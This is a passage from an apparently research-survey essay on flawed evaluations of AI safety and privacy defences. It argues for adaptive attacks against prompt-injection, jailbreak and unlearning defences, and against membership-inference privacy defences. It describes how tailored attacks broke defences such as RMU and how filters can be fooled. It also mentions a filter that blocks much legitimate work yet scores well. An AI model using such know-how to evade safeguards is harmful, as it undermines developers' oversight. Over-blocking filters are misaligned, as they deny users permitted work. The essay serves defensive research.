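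The low counts for the last two norms understate their value. Releasing code and models rarely prevents a mistake, but it helps others find the mistake sooner. Circuit Breakers released both, and others refuted its white-box claim in less than two months. Stating the threat model has no row because it would not have caught any of these failures by itself, but without a stated threat model, nobody could tell whether RMU had failed.

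A stronger attack can't fix every faulty test. Zhang and colleagues criticised testing software that shows a filter the plain request behind an attack instead of the disguised version. This flaw inflated one defence's measured benefit by 18 to 60 percentage points in six of seven combinations of model and attack. A better disguise would make no difference to such a test. The remedy is to record what each part of the system receives during the test.

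### The same flaw in privacy defences

Research on privacy has repeated these mistakes with a different kind of attack, membership inference, which tries to determine from a trained model whether a particular record, such as a patient's file, was in its training data. In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) re-tested five defences on CIFAR-10 and found that earlier evaluations had understated the leakage by about a factor of ten.

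Much of the error came from averaging. Researchers usually report the share of training records that an attacker identifies while wrongly naming only 0.1% of the records that were not used. On a model without a defence, this share was 4% across all pictures. When Aerni and colleagues used 20,000 trained models to measure each picture separately, the attacker succeeded 99.9% of the time on the most vulnerable one.

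They illustrate the problem with an absurd "defence" that protects everyone except one person, whose membership it announces. For a dataset *D* with |*D*| records, any attack on it satisfies

$$\text{members identified}\;\le\;\text{non-members wrongly named}+\frac{1}{|D|},$$

where both quantities are shares. With 50,000 records, the attacker's advantage is at most 0.002 percentage points. The usual test would rate this defence as almost perfectly private, and adding more records would improve its score, while the one person would still have no privacy.

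Training thousands of models for every defence would take too much compute. Aerni and colleagues instead planted records that they expected to be about as exposed as the worst real ones, and trained 64 models per defence. Measured leakage rose by a factor of two to more than fifty. A defence that trains its final model only on synthetic pictures was the second worst, with the attacker identifying 72.2% of the planted members, though it had earlier looked like one of the most private.

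Tailoring the attack mattered for only two of the five defences. One of them, HAMP, hides how confident the model is, which disables the standard attack. An attack that uses only the model's predicted labels, a type already published, almost tripled the measured leakage. The other three defences failed against the standard attack once the researchers aimed it at the most vulnerable records. For privacy, testing the worst case therefore mattered more than adapting the attack, while the reverse was true for most of the language-model defences.

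SELENA failed even though its developers had proved that part of the system leaks nothing about a record when someone queries it on that record alone. A record also affects the model's answers about similar records, which the proof did not cover. The developers thought pairs of records similar enough to leak information this way were unlikely to occur in practice, but Aerni and colleagues found some in CIFAR-10.

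The study also adds the norm of comparing a defence with a well-tuned simple alternative, which the lists for image classifiers gave less weight. Aerni and colleagues used DP-SGD, a standard training method that limits each record's influence and adds noise. They set the noise so low that the method's mathematical guarantee became meaningless, yet defences with similar accuracy still leaked at least 5.5 times as much. They used only one dataset and rebuilt the defences themselves, so the exact factors may not carry over to other data.

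### Why developers did not carry the norms over

By 2020 nearly every new image-classifier defence came with some kind of adaptive test. A few years later, developers were again relying on fixed attacks to test language-model defences, and Nasr and colleagues judge that testing had become worse than it was for image classifiers a decade earlier.

They trace much of this to the attacks. On images, a simple program finds harmful changes far better than any person can, so a developer could run one and expect a fairly tough test. Researchers built similar programs for language models, but these were slow, needed careful tuning and did worse than skilled people. Rando and colleagues add that many of the best attacks on language models use persuasion or long conversations, which are hard to turn into a number that a program can maximise. A developer could therefore run a respected attack in good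 faith, see it fail, and conclude that the defence worked.

Shared benchmarks made this worse. A fixed collection of attacks is quick to run and gives a score that readers can compare across papers. But *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that a detector that does 10% better on such a collection is typically no harder for an adaptive attacker to evade. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) finds that most security tests of agents still use a fixed attack and omit the false alarm rate. A filter that blocks 40% of legitimate work can therefore look excellent in a paper if it stops 95% of attacks.

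Researchers disagree about how publishing contributes to these failures. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) argues that attacks are easier to publish, because one surprising success makes a clear story, while a claim that a defence works is hard to validate and may later prove false. In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) complain that reviewers demand near-perfect defences and often suspect, without evidence, that a defence was inadequately tested. By contrast, *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* says that reviewers are drawn to bold claims and miss obvious errors.

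Both complaints can be true. Reviewers who can't quickly tell a good test from a bad one will reject some sound defences with modest results and accept some broken ones with impressive results. That would reward developers for reporting a very low attack success rate and give them little reason to look for the attack that would raise it. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence in these papers comes from experience and examples, and none of them measures how much incentives matter.

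Developers are adopting these norms unevenly. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (November 2026) looked at earlier defences for agents that browse the web. One team had trained its defence to resist attacks with adaptive text, another had tested its defence with a single fixed instruction aimed at it, and a third had not considered tailored attacks.

### Objections to mandatory adaptive testing

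The most common complaint about adaptive testing is its cost. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* tested its defence, RETA, against adaptive attacks on 40 cases because running every attack on all 420 was "prohibitively expensive". Developers can avoid most of the cost when a defence is weak by starting with a handful of cases and running the large test only if the defence survives. If a tailored attack succeeds on half of all cases, a tester who tries ten has a 99.9% chance of seeing at least one success. Showing with 95% confidence that an attack succeeds on fewer than 5% of cases takes about 60 cases without a single success.

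Shared software also reduces the work of testing against adaptive attackers. *AutoDojo* (2026) provides a reusable program that develops new prompt injections for each defence. *APEX* (2026) used three public attack programs, each of which produced a separate attack for every defence in the comparison. These programs have the same objective whatever the defence, so they adapt more than a static evaluation but less than a fully tailored attack. *Claudini* goes further by having AI agents write the attack method, and describes its results as a lower bound on what such agents can do.

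Reproducing the tests is harder. Companies often change their models without notice, as Rando and colleagues point out, so a later tester may face a different system. Developers can reduce the problem by publishing the attacks that worked, or sharing them privately if they are dangerous. A successful attack is easy to repeat on a fixed copy of the system, but a search that found nothing is much harder to interpret without its code and full records.

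Eykholt and colleagues object more fundamentally that many attacks assume access no real attacker would have. They examine a 2023 attack on a program that flags suspicious access to patient records. The attack assumes a doctor or nurse who can see inside the program and knows some or all of the hospital's access log. Even the weaker version requires knowing 30% of a week's log, or about 24,700 entries, whereas a doctor who sees 20 patients every day would observe about 140 entries. They argue that such assumptions force developers to perfect an isolated model, even though a real system could notice the attacker preparing and intervene.

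A test should cover the whole system, including measures such as account bans. A method for spotting suspicious queries is also a defence, and an attacker who knows about it will try to make the queries look normal.

Developers can still learn something about a black-box claim from a break under white-box access, provided that they report it separately. Carlini and colleagues hold that an attack outside the stated threat model is useful research but does not break the defence. A reasonable exception is a text that anyone could copy into a chat window, like the one Łucki and colleagues found for RMU, which also counts against the black-box claim. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* treats the earlier papers fairly by presenting its results as those of a harder test than theirs, not as corrections.

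Requiring adaptive tests need not mean dropping static ones. Rerunning old attacks is the easiest way to learn whether an update has reopened a known weakness. Nasr and colleagues also accept that filters have practical value because they stop some unskilled attackers. Static tests remain useful as long as developers describe a good result as resistance to known attacks.

Experience up to 2020 suggests that requiring adaptive tests would also produce many weak ones, like those Tramèr and colleagues found in most of the papers they examined. There are signs of the same problem now. *AutoDojo*'s attacks sometimes succeeded less often than the static ones, especially against weak defences. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* gives its attacker at most ten rounds, while Nasr and colleagues' search often needed dozens of queries and kept improving up to 100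 or 200.

*RATION* (2026), which presents a defence for AI agents, allows a larger budget of up to 200 runs of the agent for each task. But it optimised its attacks only against its own defence, and acknowledges that its figures may therefore make rival defences look stronger than they are. This makes the comparison harder on RATION than on its rivals, which is safer than a developer favouring its own defence.

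A requirement should therefore include evidence that the attack is strong. One warning sign is an adaptive attack that does worse than the standard one, as the attack by Narisetty and colleagues did against Progent. For filters, Zimmermann and colleagues add a check that reverses the goal, so that the attack must find an input the filter *does* flag. An attack that finds the ordinary planted weakness but fails the reversed test probably doesn't take the filter into account.

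Rando and colleagues raise the deepest objection, that security problems in language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the older image problems. Researchers have no agreed definition of a harmful answer, and there is no natural limit on what an attacker may type. Some "attacks" are trivial, such as asking a model to repeat harmful text that the user supplied. Scoring can become circular, because a defence that blocks answers using the test's own judge will get a perfect score. For unlearning and backdoors, the best comparison is a model trained without the relevant data, which can cost millions of dollars for a large model. Researchers have not fully solved even the well-defined image problem after a decade of work.

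These difficulties affect static tests just as much, because a fixed set of prompts needs the same definition of harm and the same judge. Rando and colleagues want researchers to say whether a paper aims to expose a practical danger or to advance scientific understanding, and for the second purpose to choose narrow problems with exact definitions. They do not recommend giving up on adaptive attacks.

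Some problems already have clear tests of success. A program can check whether an agent sent an email or whether a backdoor changed a label, and a multiple-choice test can show whether a model has recovered answers it was trained to forget. Success is harder to define for harmful text, but Anthropic's bounty shows that a developer can define it closely enough to pay people for achieving it. The definition was imperfect, since some participants exploited the scoring, but outsiders could still see what Anthropic was claiming and what would have refuted it.
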